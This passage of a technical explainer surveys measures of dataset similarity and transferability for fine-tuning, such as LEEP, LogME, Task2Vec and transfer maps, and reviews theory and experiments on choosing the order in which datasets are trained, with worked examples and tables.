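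The CLS can overstate the difference between datasets for deep networks, because it tests each model on the other dataset without letting it adapt. A language model trained to answer with letters could fail a true-or-false test on the same subject, though a little further training would correct the format. Sun and colleagues' version for deep networks trains a shared set of features on both datasets and freezes them. It then trains a separate output layer for each dataset and tests that layer on the other dataset. Averaging the two directions also hides any asymmetry, although the gap in each direction is still available.

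### Measures that depend on a model

Fine-tuning the same pretrained model on each dataset produces two models to compare. Lange, Strötgen and colleagues (2021), in *To Share or not to Share*, ran both models on the target's inputs and collected the features from their last layers. They then found the matrix W that best maps the source model's features onto the target model's. If the features already match, W is the identity matrix I, which changes nothing. The distance between the models is therefore

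|W − I|.

The formula measures how large a transformation the features need, but not how well they match afterwards. The distance between two models could therefore be small even if the best mapping fits badly.

Magakyan, Reisizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative and Efficient Fine-tuning*, compared LoRA adapters, the small corrections that LoRA adds to frozen weights. An adapter of rank r can change a layer's output in only r independent directions. If the columns of Q_A and Q_B are perpendicular unit vectors covering those directions for two adapters, their similarity is

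‖Q_AᵀQ_B‖ / √r,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are all perpendicular. Two random sets of 16 directions in a layer with 4,096 outputs would score about 0.06. Adapters for counting letters and counting numbers in a list had a relatively high similarity, and both also resembled adapters for counting letters in a sentence. But the measure ignores which way an adapter pushes along each direction, so two adapters with exactly opposite effects would score 1.

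Task embeddings represent a whole dataset as one vector. Task2Vec adapts a reference network to the dataset and measures how sensitive its predictions are to each weight, using the Fisher information:

F_i = average of (∂ log P(y|x,θ)/∂θ_i)².

Datasets that rely on the same weights get similar vectors. But squaring removes the sign, so reversing the labels can leave the vector unchanged. In a logistic classifier, the vector stays exactly the same because reversing the labels only reverses the sign of the learned weights. Magakyan and colleagues write that such methods are considered infeasible for language tasks because the models are so large. That is too strong for smaller models, since Lange and colleagues included task embeddings in their experiments with BERT, an early language model.

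Transferability scores estimate how well a source-trained model will suit a target without fine-tuning it there. Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, argue that such a score should be directed, because moving from a hard task to an easy one differs from the reverse. Their score, the log expected empirical prediction, takes three steps:

1. Run the source classifier on each target input x to get its probability m(z|x) for every source label z.
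2. Use the target's true labels to estimate P(y|z), how often target label y goes with source label z.
3. Predict the target labels by combining the two, and average the log probability of the correct ones.

The formula is

LEEP = (1/n) Σ log(Σ P(yᵢ|z) m(z|xᵢ)),

where the outer sum runs over the n target examples and the inner one over source labels. Suppose a target has two equally common classes, and the source classifier gives 90% probability to one source label for the first class and 90% to another for the second. The combined probability of the correct answer is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the LEEP score is log 0.82, or −0.20. The best possible score is 0.

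The calculation needs only one pass of the target data through the model. But step 2 learns whatever correspondence exists between the labels, so a perfect classifier for film-review dataset A gets the best possible score on dataset B, where every label is reversed. Another weakness, noted in *PACTran* (2022), is that LEEP estimates P(y|z) and calculates the score on the same examples, so the score behaves more like a training error than an error on new data.

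LEEP also needs a source model with a fixed set of labels. You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, removed this requirement by using the model's features instead of its predictions. They freeze the features F of the target examples and consider every linear predictor w that could turn them into the labels y. The score is

LogME = (1/n) max log ∫ P(y|F,w,β) P(w|α) dw,

where α controls how large the weights w are expected to be, β controls the expected noise in the labels, and the maximum is over both. As *Transferability Metrics for Object Detection* (2023) notes, the features usually come from the layer before the output. Averaging over all predictors instead of choosing the best one reduces overfitting. You and colleagues report that LogME was up to 3,000 times faster than fine-tuning and used 1% of the memory.

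LogME also fails to detect swapped labels, because the same features predict the labels equally well after the swap. It measures how well a linear model can predict the labels from frozen features, but fine-tuning could change those features. To estimate the effect of a source dataset, a developer would need to compare the original model's LogME score on the target dataset with the score of the model trained on the source.

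The cosine between gradients asks whether a training step on A would also help with B:

cos(g_A, g_B) = g_A·g_B / (‖g_A‖ ‖g_B‖).

A small step of plain gradient descent on A changes the loss on B by about −η g_A·g_B, so the step lowers B's loss if the cosine between the two gradients is positive and raises it if the cosine is negative. The gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 1) from the earlier gradient surgery example have a cosine of −0.71. In the example of reviews with opposite answers, a model that initially gives "yes" and "no" equal probability has exactly opposite gradients on the two datasets, so their cosine is −1.

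The calculation needs gradients from both datasets but no training. The result applies only to the current weights, so it can change as training continues. It is also the same whichever dataset comes first, so it cannot by itself show which order would be better.

The table lists what each measure requires and whether it would detect the swapped answers in the film-review example. "No" in the training column means the measure needs no training beyond an existing embedding or language model.

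| Measure | Needs labels | Needs training | Symmetric or directed | Detects swapped answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary overlap | No | No | Symmetric | No |
| KL divergence | No | No | Directed | No |
| Nearest-neighbour similarity | No | No | Directed | No |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | No | No | Symmetric | No |
| Earth mover's distance | No, except to average by category | No | Symmetric | No |
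| Proxy A-distance | No | A classifier to separate the datasets | Symmetric | No |
| OTDD | Yes | No | Symmetric | No |
| Cross-Learning Score | Yes | Models on both datasets | Symmetric average of two directed gaps | Yes |
| Aligned features | Yes | A model on each dataset | Directed | Not reliably |
| LoRA adapter overlap | Yes | An adapter on each dataset | Symmetric | Not reliably |
| Task2Vec | Yes | A reference network adapted to each dataset | Directed | Not reliably |
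| LEEP | Yes | A classifier on the source | Directed | No |
| LogME | Yes, for the target | A model on the source | Directed | No |
| Gradient cosine | Yes | No | Symmetric | Yes |

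## How well does similarity predict whether one dataset will help another?

Similarity measures usually beat random choice at finding a helpful source dataset, but often by a small margin, and they can rank a harmful source highly. Measuring each source's effect in trial fine-tuning runs has worked better, but it did not reliably predict the best training order.

### How to test a predictor

Suppose a developer has four possible source datasets for one target dataset, and two ways to rank the sources from most to least promising. A source's real gain is its improvement over training on the target alone. The numbers are invented.

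| Source | Real gain | Rank by method 1 | Rank by method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | +4 pp | 2 | 1 |
| Q | +3 pp | 1 | 2 |
| R | +1 pp | 3 | 4 |
| S | −9 pp | 4 | 3 |

Rank correlation measures how closely the predicted order matches the real one. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a source's predicted and real ranks, and n is the number of sources. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for random ones. Both methods score 0.8, since each swaps two neighbouring sources, but their mistakes have different costs. A developer who uses only the top source loses 1 pp with method 1 and nothing with method 2. A developer who uses the top three includes the harmful source S only with method 2.

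Regret is the target score with the best available source minus the score with the chosen one. Neither regret nor rank correlation shows whether a source will help. If every gain in the table were 5 percentage points lower, both measures would stay the same, but all four sources would lower the target score. A useful test therefore also counts how many harmful sources the method identified and how many helpful ones it rejected.

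Studies of language tasks often report normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure borrowed from research on search engines. It first calculates

DCG = Σ (2^sᵢ − 1) / log₂(i + 1),

where sᵢ is the target score with the source at position i, so sources lower in the ranking count for less. It then divides this total by the total for the ideal ranking, which gives 100% for a perfect order. NDCG can be high for a poor ranking if the sources hardly differ. In one group of tasks studied by Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, ranking sources by size scored 91.6%. Yet it put the best source 19th out of 32 on average, which is worse than the 16.5 expected from a random order.

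### Choosing an intermediate task

Vu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on one task (the source) and then another, for every pair of 33 language tasks. They compared two ways of ranking the sources. Text embeddings average the model's representations of the inputs, while task embeddings are adapted from Task2Vec, so they also use the labels. The table shows the best source's average position in each ranking of 32 candidates. Sources can't be ranked by size when they all have 1,000 examples.

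| Targets | Training examples | By size | By text embeddings | By task embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | All | 8.5 | 13.1 | 6.2 |
| Question answering | All | 13.8 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Word labelling | All | 19.2 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Classification | 1,000 per task | – | 13.2 | 11.6 |
| Question answering | 1,000 per task | – | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Word labelling | 1,000 per task | – | 10.1 | 5.5 |

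Text embeddings were only a little better than random for classification. They did much better for question answering and word labelling, where many of the datasets came from the same place, such as Wikipedia. Vu and colleagues suggest that text embeddings mainly capture domain, so they fail when something else determines transfer. Both methods missed some surprising cases. With 1,000 examples per task, a dataset for rating the similarity of two sentences was the best source for six of the 11 classification targets. A reading-comprehension dataset gained most from word-labelling tasks, even though they look very different from it.

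Choosing a good source dataset matters most when target data is scarce. With all the data, the best source from the same group as the target improved the target score by an average of 5.4%. When the target had only 1,000 examples, the improvement was 47%.

Later researchers looked for better embeddings. Poth and colleagues reported in 2021 that averaged sentence embeddings were effective for choosing source datasets. In *Efficiently Tuned Parameters are Task Embeddings* (2022), Zhou, Xu and McAuley represented each task by the small set of weights that a method such as LoRA trains. These weights predicted transfer better than earlier methods did on 11 classification and 11 question-answering tasks.

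Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found smaller advantages in a retest, *Exploring the Effectiveness and Consistency of Task Selection in Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning*. They paired 13 sources with 10 targets, using prompt tuning on T5, a 2020 language model, and three seeds per pair. The last column gives the average target score after training on the source each method ranked first.

| How the source was chosen | NDCG | Average target score |
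|---|---|---|
| No source | – | 77.2 |
| At random | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Largest dataset | 78.0 | 77.7 |
| Most similar sentence embeddings | 79.3 | 77.9 |
| Most similar trained prompts | 81.9 | 78.1 |

The best of these methods gained only half a point over a random choice. Comparing the prompts vector by vector instead of averaging them raised NDCG to 82.5%. A source may have less influence in prompt tuning than in full fine-tuning, because prompt tuning freezes the model.

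The best source also changed with the random seed. For COPA, a question-answering dataset with 400 training examples, the best source was another question-answering dataset with one seed, a sentence-similarity dataset with the second and a paraphrase dataset with the third. A predictor that uses only the data cannot match a ranking that changes from run to run. Researchers should therefore report how well the ranking from one seed predicts the ranking from another, because that limits how accurate any predictor can be.

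### When similar datasets do harm

A developer cannot tell from a ranking of sources when to use none. Lange and colleagues studied this problem on 33 datasets for labelling names, grammatical roles or expressions of time. Vocabulary overlap was one of the best predictors when only the domain changed. Their own measure, which compares the features of two trained models, was the best when the task changed. Text and task embeddings ranked the best source slightly lower on average than dataset size did, the reverse of most of Vu and colleagues' results.

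When Lange and colleagues moved from labelling times to labelling names, training on the most similar source dataset lowered the F1 score by an average of 0.9 points. (F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.) They therefore trained a classifier to predict from a similarity value whether transfer would be positive, neutral or negative. For the move from times to names, the classifier correctly selected no source dataset.

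The same classifier was also better at choosing several sources together. On labelling times in Usenet posts, a model trained only on the target scored 60.5. Training first on the most similar source added 10.9 points, training first on all eight sources added 10.2, and training first on the six the classifier selected added 24.0. However, the classifier had to be trained on measured results from other source-target pairs, which took many fine-tuning runs to produce.

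Vocabulary overlap takes much less computation to measure, and Williams, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found evidence in its favour in *DoDo Learning*. They trained classifiers to detect abuse in tweets sent to male footballers, female footballers, male UK MPs and female UK MPs. When they tested each classifier on the other three groups, its score correlated at 0.7 with the vocabulary overlap between the two sets of tweets.

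The four groups give 12 combinations of training and test data but only six overlaps, and much of the correlation may reflect one contrast between football and politics. Williams and colleagues also correlated overlap with the classifier's score on the new group rather than its gain over a classifier trained on that group. A group whose tweets are hard to classify would therefore produce low scores whatever the source. Further training on only 125 tweets from the new group notably improved the classifiers in almost every case, so a low score before fine-tuning is weak evidence that a source will do lasting harm.

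Sun and colleagues tested their Cross-Learning Score, which averages how much worse each dataset's model does on the other dataset. In seven simulated settings, the score had a perfect rank correlation with the similarity they had built into the data. For the optimal transport dataset distance, the correlation ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the five settings where it applied. These correlations show how well each method recovers a known similarity. In further simulations, the benefit of pooling two datasets fell steadily as the Cross-Learning Score rose.

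They then used records from 11 hospitals to predict whether patients would survive after intensive care. One hospital was the target, and the score placed six of the others in a "positive transfer" zone and four in an "ambiguous" one. Pooling a hospital's data with the target's reduced the error, averaged over the two hospitals, for all six in the positive zone and three of the four in the ambiguous zone. The average reduction was 5.9% in the positive zone and 3.0% in the ambiguous zone. The score placed no hospital in the "negative transfer" zone, so this test cannot show whether the score identifies harmful sources.

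In a second test, which included harmful sources, Sun and colleagues trained an image network on one dataset and then fine-tuned it on a small collection of dog and wolf pictures. Training first on cats and dogs raised the error on the target by 7.9%, and training first on horses and camels raised it by 9.0%. The score correctly placed both in the negative zone. Training first on a second collection of dogs and wolves reduced the error on the target by 5.0%, but reversing the order raised the error on the second collection by 11.0%. The score averages the two directions and classed this pair as ambiguous, although a developer interested only in the first collection would have benefited. The test had only three sources, which is too few to show how often the score would be right.

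Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, describe one way similarity can do harm. They analysed what a two-layer network learns from one set of classes and how it then represents new ones. A new class that resembled the training data formed a tighter cluster, which is useful. But if two new classes resembled the same training class, greater similarity made them harder to tell apart. For example, a network trained to separate cats from dogs might give dogs and wolves nearly the same features. Yoo and colleagues did not train the network further on the new classes, and doing so could reduce the problem.

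### Measuring transfer directly

Most of these studies compared datasets that differed in subject, style and task at once, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Siboni and Rostami kept the subject the same and varied the task. They used GPT-5-mini to turn passages from 110 papers on movement and its disorders into eight types of task:

- filling in a blank;
- multiple choice with one correct answer;
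- multiple choice with several correct answers;
- matching terms to definitions;
- writing definitions;
- explaining causes;
- answering multi-hop questions, which require two pieces of evidence;
- criticising research methods.

Each run trained a model on 6,000 examples divided equally among one or more task types, then tested it on a type not in the training data. Because the total was fixed, adding a task type left fewer examples of the others. The study included 751 runs on Mistral-24B and five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

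For each target T, Siboni and Rostami fitted an additive model to the accuracy y_T:

y_T = μ_T + Σ β(S→T) z_S + ε.

Here z_S is 1 if the training mixture includes source S and 0 otherwise, β(S→T) is the estimated effect of that source, μ_T is a constant and ε is the remaining error. The model assumes that each source has the same effect whatever else is in the mixture.

The individual coefficients are hard to interpret because larger mixtures might help regardless of what they contain. If d is the number of sources and γ is a benefit for each added source, then for any number c,

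Σ (β_S + c) z_S + (γ − c) d = Σ β_S z_S + γ d,

since d is the sum of all the z_S. Both versions predict the same accuracies, so no experiment of this kind can choose between them. Differences between sources do not have this problem. Siboni and Rostami therefore subtract the average coefficient from each one. If three sources had coefficients of +4, +1 and −2, their centred effects would be +3, 0 and −3. A centred effect is the change in target accuracy when that source replaces an average one. Siboni and Rostami call the full set of these effects the transfer map.

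A fit based on which sources were in a mixture explained 77% of the variation in target accuracy on held-out mixtures for Qwen3-32B and 75% for Mistral-24B. A fit based only on the number of sources explained 11% and 0.3%. Adding an interaction for every pair of sources to the first fit raised its figures to 84% and 85%, so assuming that each source has a separate effect captures most of the pattern but not all of it.

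Several effects depended on the direction of transfer. These are the centred effects for five pairs on Qwen3-32B, in percentage points:

| Task A | Task B | Effect of A on B | Effect of B on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Multi-hop questions | +5.3 | −1.2 |
| Definitions | Causal explanations | +2.5 | −2.3 |
| Causal explanations | Critiques | +3.1 | −2.4 |
| Multi-hop questions | Causal explanations | +10.7 | +2.6 |
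| Multi-hop questions | Critiques | −3.9 | −9.7 |

Training on definitions helped with multi-hop questions, but training on multi-hop questions hurt performance on definitions. A symmetric similarity score gives this pair a single number, so it must be misleading in one direction, as with Chen and colleagues' code repair and translation. Adding multi-hop data to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 percentage points, so the data was harmful and not just less helpful than better sources.

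The two directions differed clearly in 14 of the 28 pairs on Qwen3-32B and in 13 on Mistral-24B. If transfer were symmetric, about one or two pairs would show a difference by chance at the 95% confidence level. Only three pairs on Qwen and four on Mistral had effects with opposite signs that were both clearly different from zero.

None of these runs included training on the target. A developer with target data would fine-tune on it afterwards, which could shrink the differences between sources or change which one was best.

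### Similarity against the transfer map

To choose a mixture, Siboni and Rostami kept every source whose coefficient was positive before centring. Before training the models, they recorded the gains they predicted compared with training on all seven sources. Across eight combinations of model, corpus and target, the predictions were wrong by an average of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for a prediction of no change. On Qwen3-32B, the chosen mixture raised accuracy from 22% to 34% on multi-hop questions and from 8% to 16% on critiques. In two of the eight combinations, both with causal explanations as the target, the map predicted a small gain but accuracy fell by less than the test could reliably detect.

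They also compared the map with other ways of selecting sources. The similarity method chose the sources whose questions and answers had embeddings closest to the target's. Another method trained a model on each source alone, measured the model's score on the target, and combined the highest-scoring sources. The table shows how many percentage points higher the map's mixture scored than each alternative. A negative number means the alternative scored higher.

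| Model and target | All seven sources | Most similar sources | Highest-scoring sources | Single best source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, causal explanations | +1.2 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −2.4 |
| Qwen, multi-hop | +13.2 | +3.1 | +2.7 | −1.4 |
| Qwen, critiques | +8.6 | +8.1 | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| Mistral, causal explanations | +2.2 | +1.4 | −0.3 | −2.1 |
| Mistral, multi-hop | +17.2 | +9.7 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
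| Mistral, critiques | +7.8 | +7.5 | +0.1 | +1.4 |

Choosing sources by similarity worked about as well as using the map for causal explanations, where the choice of sources made little difference. It worked less well than the map for multi-hop questions and critiques, where one source was very harmful. The two resemble each other, with long answers about the same research, but training on either one hurt performance on the other. For critiques, the similarity method chose multi-hop questions as a source on both models. For multi-hop questions, it left critiques out at first, but included them when Siboni and Rostami let it choose five sources. The map's lead then grew to 12.9 percentage points on Qwen and 15.9 on Mistral.

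The similarity method's first mixture for multi-hop questions on Mistral left out critiques, the harmful source, but still finished 9.7 percentage points behind because it also left out definitions, the most helpful source.

Methods that measured each source's effect on the target performed nearly as well as the map without fitting an additive model. Training on only the best source often matched the map, although training on just one source lowered accuracy on the other tasks. A developer with seven candidate sources could find the best one in seven runs. These comparisons used one seed each, so gaps of a point or two may be due to chance.

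The scoring may exaggerate some of the gains. An answer to an open question counted as correct if its embedding was close enough to that of a reference answer written by GPT-5-mini, which makes the score sensitive to format. On Mistral critiques, 94.4% of answers had more than one sentence after training on all seven sources, compared with 0.2% after training on the map's mixture. When Siboni and Rostami counted only one-sentence answers, six of the eight changes kept their direction, including the two largest gains, but the other two disappeared or reversed. Smaller mixtures also contain more examples from each source, so some of the apparent benefit of dropping a harmful source may come from extra training on the rest.

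### Does the map carry over?

The transfer map changed little between models. For effects on the three hardest targets, the Qwen3-32B and Mistral-24B maps had a correlation of 0.88. Maps fitted separately on four smaller Qwen models had correlations of 0.76 to 0.92 with the 32B map. Siboni and Rostami also trained the smaller models on mixtures chosen with the 32B map. These mixtures beat training on all sources in 11 of 12 tests, by an average of 4.4 percentage points. Mixtures chosen with a map fitted separately at each model size gained 6.5 points, so using the 32B map lost about a third of the gain.

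The map did not carry over well to another corpus. Siboni and Rostami repeated the experiment with 951 abstracts on cancer immunotherapy, using the same eight types of task and Qwen3-32B. The new map correlated at only 0.55 with the first Qwen map and 0.28 with the Mistral one. Critiques still did the most harm to multi-hop questions, but choosing mixtures from the map no longer gave a measurable gain over the broadest mixture tested. The second corpus also had much less training data, shorter documents and a tenth as many test questions, so the change of subject may not be the cause of these differences.

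A developer with a new corpus would therefore need a new map, but fitting one can take fairly little compute. On the first corpus, maps fitted to 24 randomly chosen runs achieved 96% of the full map's gain on Qwen3-32B. For a model of that size, 24 runs took about 22 hours on a single GPU.

### A good source is not always best last

Siboni and Rostami also tested whether the map could predict the effect of training order. They trained on the same examples from two sources in consecutive blocks, in both orders. They predicted that accuracy on the target would be higher when the more helpful source came last, by half the difference between the two sources' effects. In the Qwen3-4B map, for example, the effects of definitions and critiques on multi-hop questions differed by 16.6 pp, so accuracy should be 8.3 pp higher when definitions come last.

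The experiment used 99 runs, with three seeds for each order. These are the results for the seven tests of the prediction:

| Sources | Target | Model size | Gain with the more helpful source last | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions, critiques | Multi-hop | 1.7B | +8.21 pp | 7.11 to 9.30 |
| Definitions, critiques | Multi-hop | 4B | +9.55 pp | 6.89 to 12.21 |
| Definitions, critiques | Multi-hop | 8B | +9.62 pp | 2.17 to 17.07 |
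| Multi-hop, single-answer choice | Causal explanations | 4B | −0.66 pp | −1.74 to 0.42 |
| Definitions, multiple-answer choice | Causal explanations | 4B | −5.51 pp | −8.24 to −2.77 |
| Multi-hop, multiple-answer choice | Causal explanations | 4B | −0.27 pp | −3.01 to 2.46 |
| Single-answer choice, causal explanations | Definitions | 4B | +2.08 pp | −0.87 to 5.03 |

Of the five pairs of sources, the prediction was accurate for one, definitions and critiques, at all three model sizes. Another pair showed a clear effect in the opposite direction, and the remaining three showed no clear effect.

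Siboni and Rostami chose three more pairs as controls before measuring how much the sources in each pair differed. One pair turned out to have nearly equal sources, and their order made no detectable difference. The sources in the other two pairs differed substantially, so the same prediction applied to them. One of these pairs showed no clear order effect, and the other showed the opposite of the predicted effect, losing 4.1 pp when the more helpful source came last. Counting these two, the prediction was right for one pair, wrong for two and unresolved for four. Both pairs that went against the prediction had definitions as one source and causal explanations as the target, so the reversals may share a cause.

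For the successful pair on the 4B model, training on definitions last also beat shuffling the two sources together by 7.75 pp. With a constant learning rate, the gap between the two orders grew from 9.55 to 15.12 pp. This fits the earlier finding that a falling learning rate gives the last dataset less influence.

Predicting whether one dataset will help another is a different problem from predicting the effect of training order. The additive model records only which sources a mixture contains, so by itself it predicts the same accuracy for both orders. To predict a difference, Siboni and Rostami had to assume that the last block counts for more. That assumption leaves out how much of the first block's benefit remains after training on the second, and how the first block changes what the model learns from the second. Both depend on the pair of datasets, and a source's average effect in shuffled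 training doesn't measure either one.

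## If datasets must be trained in sequence, which order is best?

The best order depends on the purpose. In theory for linear models and in tests on small image classifiers, average performance across the datasets is usually better when the most typical dataset comes last and consecutive datasets are dissimilar. Researchers have hardly tested these two rules on large language models. A developer who cares mainly about one dataset often does better by training on it last.

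### A formula for the final error

Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, calculated how the final error of a linear network depends on training order. In their model, a few hidden factors s produce both the input x and the desired output y of each task:

x = As, y = Bs.

The matrices A and B differ from task to task. Two tasks have an input similarity of 1 if the hidden factors produce their inputs in the same way, and 0 if they produce them in unrelated ways. Output similarity is the same measure applied to the B matrices. The network starts with all weights at zero and trains on each task once, until the error stops falling.

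Averaged over random tasks with given similarities, the final error, summed over all tasks, is

‖C_out^½ (I − (I + U)⁻¹ C_in)‖².

C_in and C_out are tables of the input and output similarities, with the tasks listed in training order. I is the identity matrix, U contains only the entries of C_in above the diagonal, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. On this scale, an untrained network has an error of 1 on every task.

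The error depends on order because of U. Each similarity appears twice in C_in but only once in U, in the row of the earlier task and the column of the later one, so reordering the tasks changes U in a way the rest of the formula does not cancel.

With only two tasks, however, the error is c² − 2rc³ + c⁴ in either order, where c is the tasks' input similarity and r is their output similarity. Order starts to matter in this theory with three tasks, so the theory cannot explain pairs such as code repair and translation, where one order improved performance and the other reduced it. It also assumes that all tasks are equally difficult and have unlimited, noise-free data, whereas real datasets vary in difficulty, size and noise.

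### Three tasks worked by hand

Suppose task T has an input similarity of 0.6 to both A and B, which have an input similarity of 0.2 to each other. T is the most typical task because it has the highest average similarity to the others. All output similarities are 1, so the same hidden factors always map to the same output.

In this case the formula reduces to simple arithmetic. Let a task's level be the network's output divided by the correct output, so that 0 means untrained and 1 means correct. Each stage brings the current task's level to 1. It also changes every other task's level by the same correction multiplied by the input similarity. In the order A, B, T:

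1. Training on A raises A to 1, B to 0.2 and T to 0.6.
2. B needs another 0.8. Adding it also raises A by 0.16, to 1.16, and T by 0.48, to 1.08.
3. T is now 0.08 too high. Removing the excess lowers A and B by 0.048 each, to 1.112 and 0.952.

The total error is 0.112² + 0.048², or about 0.015. The other orders do much worse:

| Order | Final level of A | Final level of B | Final level of T | Total error |
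|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, T | 1.112 | 0.952 | 1 | 0.015 |
| T, A, B | 1.064 | 1 | 1.432 | 0.191 |
| A, T, B | 1.352 | 1 | 1.336 | 0.237 |

Swapping A and B does not change the totals, so the table covers all six orders. When T is trained first or second, later training on similar tasks pushes the network's output for T past the correct value. When T is trained last, the network has already learned most of it from A and B, so the final correction is small.

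This advantage disappears if the tasks need unrelated outputs. With output similarities of 0, the formula gives an error of 0.88 with T in the middle, 1.06 with T first and 1.07 with T last. Training T last is best only when the output similarity exceeds about 0.46. A developer who compared only the inputs of the three datasets could therefore choose the wrong order.

### Typical tasks last, dissimilar tasks together

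For longer sequences, Li and Hiratani began with tasks that were all equally similar and calculated how a small change in one pair's similarity would affect the final error. With seven tasks, a common input similarity of 0.3 and output similarities of 1, making the first two tasks more alike raises the error. Making the first and last more alike lowers it. They drew two rules from this analysis:

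- Train on the least typical task first and the most typical last.
- Put dissimilar tasks next to each other, by choosing the order with the largest total dissimilarity between neighbours.

In the three-task example, the second rule excludes putting T in the middle, because the total dissimilarity between adjacent tasks is then 0.8, compared with 1.2 when T is at either end. The first rule then puts T last.

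The two rules also apply to a chain of five tasks, A to E, in which neighbours have a similarity of 0.5 and similarity halves with each further step. Training in order from A to E gives an error of 0.61, while the order A, E, C, D, B gives 0.12. In Li and Hiratani's own calculations for chains, the error differed about sevenfold between the best and worst of the 120 orders. Evron and colleagues' sequence of 91 tasks is an extreme case of the same problem with taking small steps between tasks.

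The rules are approximate. In simulations with random similarities between tasks, putting typical tasks last clearly beat a random order when the average similarity was high, but not when it was only slightly positive.

Li and Hiratani then tested the rules on image classifiers. They made 100 sets of five tasks from each of three collections of small images. Each task was to tell two categories apart. They estimated similarity by training a network on each task alone and measuring its loss on the others, relative to its loss with shuffled labels. Both rules gave higher final accuracy than their opposites and than the average of 30 random orders. Putting typical tasks last did slightly better than putting dissimilar tasks next to each other.

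They plot these gains without giving numbers, but an earlier study, Bell and Lawrence's *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning* (2022), gives effect sizes for the second rule. Bell and Lawrence found less forgetting when neighbouring tasks were dissimilar, the opposite of what they had expected. In their first test, on artificial striped images whose true similarities they knew, the order with the most dissimilar neighbours produced 5.6 percentage points less forgetting than the order with the most similar ones.

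For tasks whose true similarity is unknown, they measured the distance from task j to task k as

g_k·H_j g_k,

where H_j is the curvature of j's loss after training on j, and g_k is the gradient of k's loss at the same weights. This estimates how sharply a training step on k would raise the loss on j. The longest path therefore puts together the tasks that should do each other the most immediate damage. It still led to less forgetting at the end:

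| Tasks | Reduction compared with shortest path | Reduction compared with random order |
|---|---|---|
| Striped images | 6.5 pp | 2.1 pp |
| Handwritten digits | 9.8 pp | 5.3 pp |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10.5 pp | 4.3 pp |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3.5 pp | 2.6 pp |

(For CIFAR-10, the paper's text gives 1.1 pp instead of 10.5 pp, but the other results in its table agree with the larger figure.)

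All four differences from the shortest path were statistically significant, but only the result for digits was significantly better than random order. The evidence is therefore stronger for avoiding a chain of similar tasks than for working out the longest path. The gain was smallest for CIFAR-100, which had ten tasks in a sequence, compared with five for CIFAR-10. Bell and Lawrence suspect that order matters less in longer sequences, the opposite of what they had expected.

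### Choosing the most dissimilar task next

Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, give a geometric reason for putting dissimilar tasks together. They use Evron and colleagues' linear model, in which w* is a setting that fits every task. Each stage is a projection, so by Pythagoras' theorem,

‖w_new − w*‖² = ‖w_old − w*‖² − ‖w_new − w_old‖².

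The farther training on a task moves the weights, the closer they end up to w*. A greedy rule therefore picks the remaining task that would move the weights the most. A version that needs less compute picks the remaining task on which the model currently has the highest loss.

Both versions beat random order on 50 random regression tasks and 50 image-classification tasks. In the image tests, Tsipory and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on features from a frozen network, with a penalty for moving far from the previous weights. Measuring the loss on 1% of the data worked about as well as using all of it. For language models, this rule would need only a quick test on a small sample of each remaining dataset. But losses on different kinds of text are hard to compare, and a dataset with many wrong labels would keep a high loss however much the model learned. The theory assumes that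 one model can fit everything, so this problem doesn't arise there.

The greedy rule can fail badly when the model sees each task only once. Tsipory and colleagues constructed collections in which it uses up the dissimilar tasks early and then drifts through the similar ones that remain, forgetting almost everything. With d weights and d − 1 tasks, the final average loss is at least

1/8 − 1/(4d),

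on a scale where the most it can be is 1. More tasks do not bring it down. For random orders, other researchers have proved that the expected loss after k stages is at most 13/√k, which does approach zero. That guarantee falls below 1/8 only after about 10,800 stages, so it offers little reassurance for a sequence of five or ten datasets. The failure also needs a specially constructed collection.

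Allowing repeats removes the failure, because the greedy rule can return to a dissimilar task. The loss then shrinks at least as fast as 1/∛k, up to a constant. A hybrid rule, which chooses greedily until the weights hardly move and then switches to random order, also avoids the failure. In tests on random data, the hybrid did better than random order but worse than the purely greedy rule.

### Forgetting, final error and performance along the way

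The best order depends on what a developer measures. In *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023) studied linear tasks that each have their own best weights, so the tasks differ in their labelling rule rather than their inputs. They derived separate formulas for forgetting and final error.

When one outlier task differs from a group of identical tasks, training it first gives the lowest final error, but training it somewhere between second place and the middle of the sequence gives the least forgetting. For example, according to the formulas, with six tasks and half as many training examples per task as weights, forgetting is lowest when the outlier is second.

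The disagreement arises partly because Lin and colleagues define forgetting as the rise in a task's error since the end of its own training stage. If the outlier comes second, the model starts that stage with weights fitted to a dissimilar task, so it learns the outlier less well and has less to forget. A developer who wants a good final model should therefore minimise the final error rather than forgetting.

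For two equally large groups of tasks, the same order is best for both goals. Lin and colleagues prove that alternating between the groups causes the least forgetting when there are four or six tasks. In small tests on handwritten digits, one of the two alternating orders always had the least forgetting, and placing an outlier task in the first half of the sequence always worked best. These results agree with Li and Hiratani's rules, although the two theories define similarity differently.

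Training on similar tasks one after another can be better if people use the model during training. Tsipory and colleagues point out that a model makes fewer errors on each new task if that task resembles the last one, even if the final average is worse. They also cite work in which each task had its own model, so nothing could be forgotten, and putting similar tasks next to each other helped because more of the earlier learning carried over. In Li and Hiratani's simulation with a tree of related tasks, the order that ended best put dissimilar tasks next to each other, but it was worse than average until about the fourth task.

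### Rules for language models

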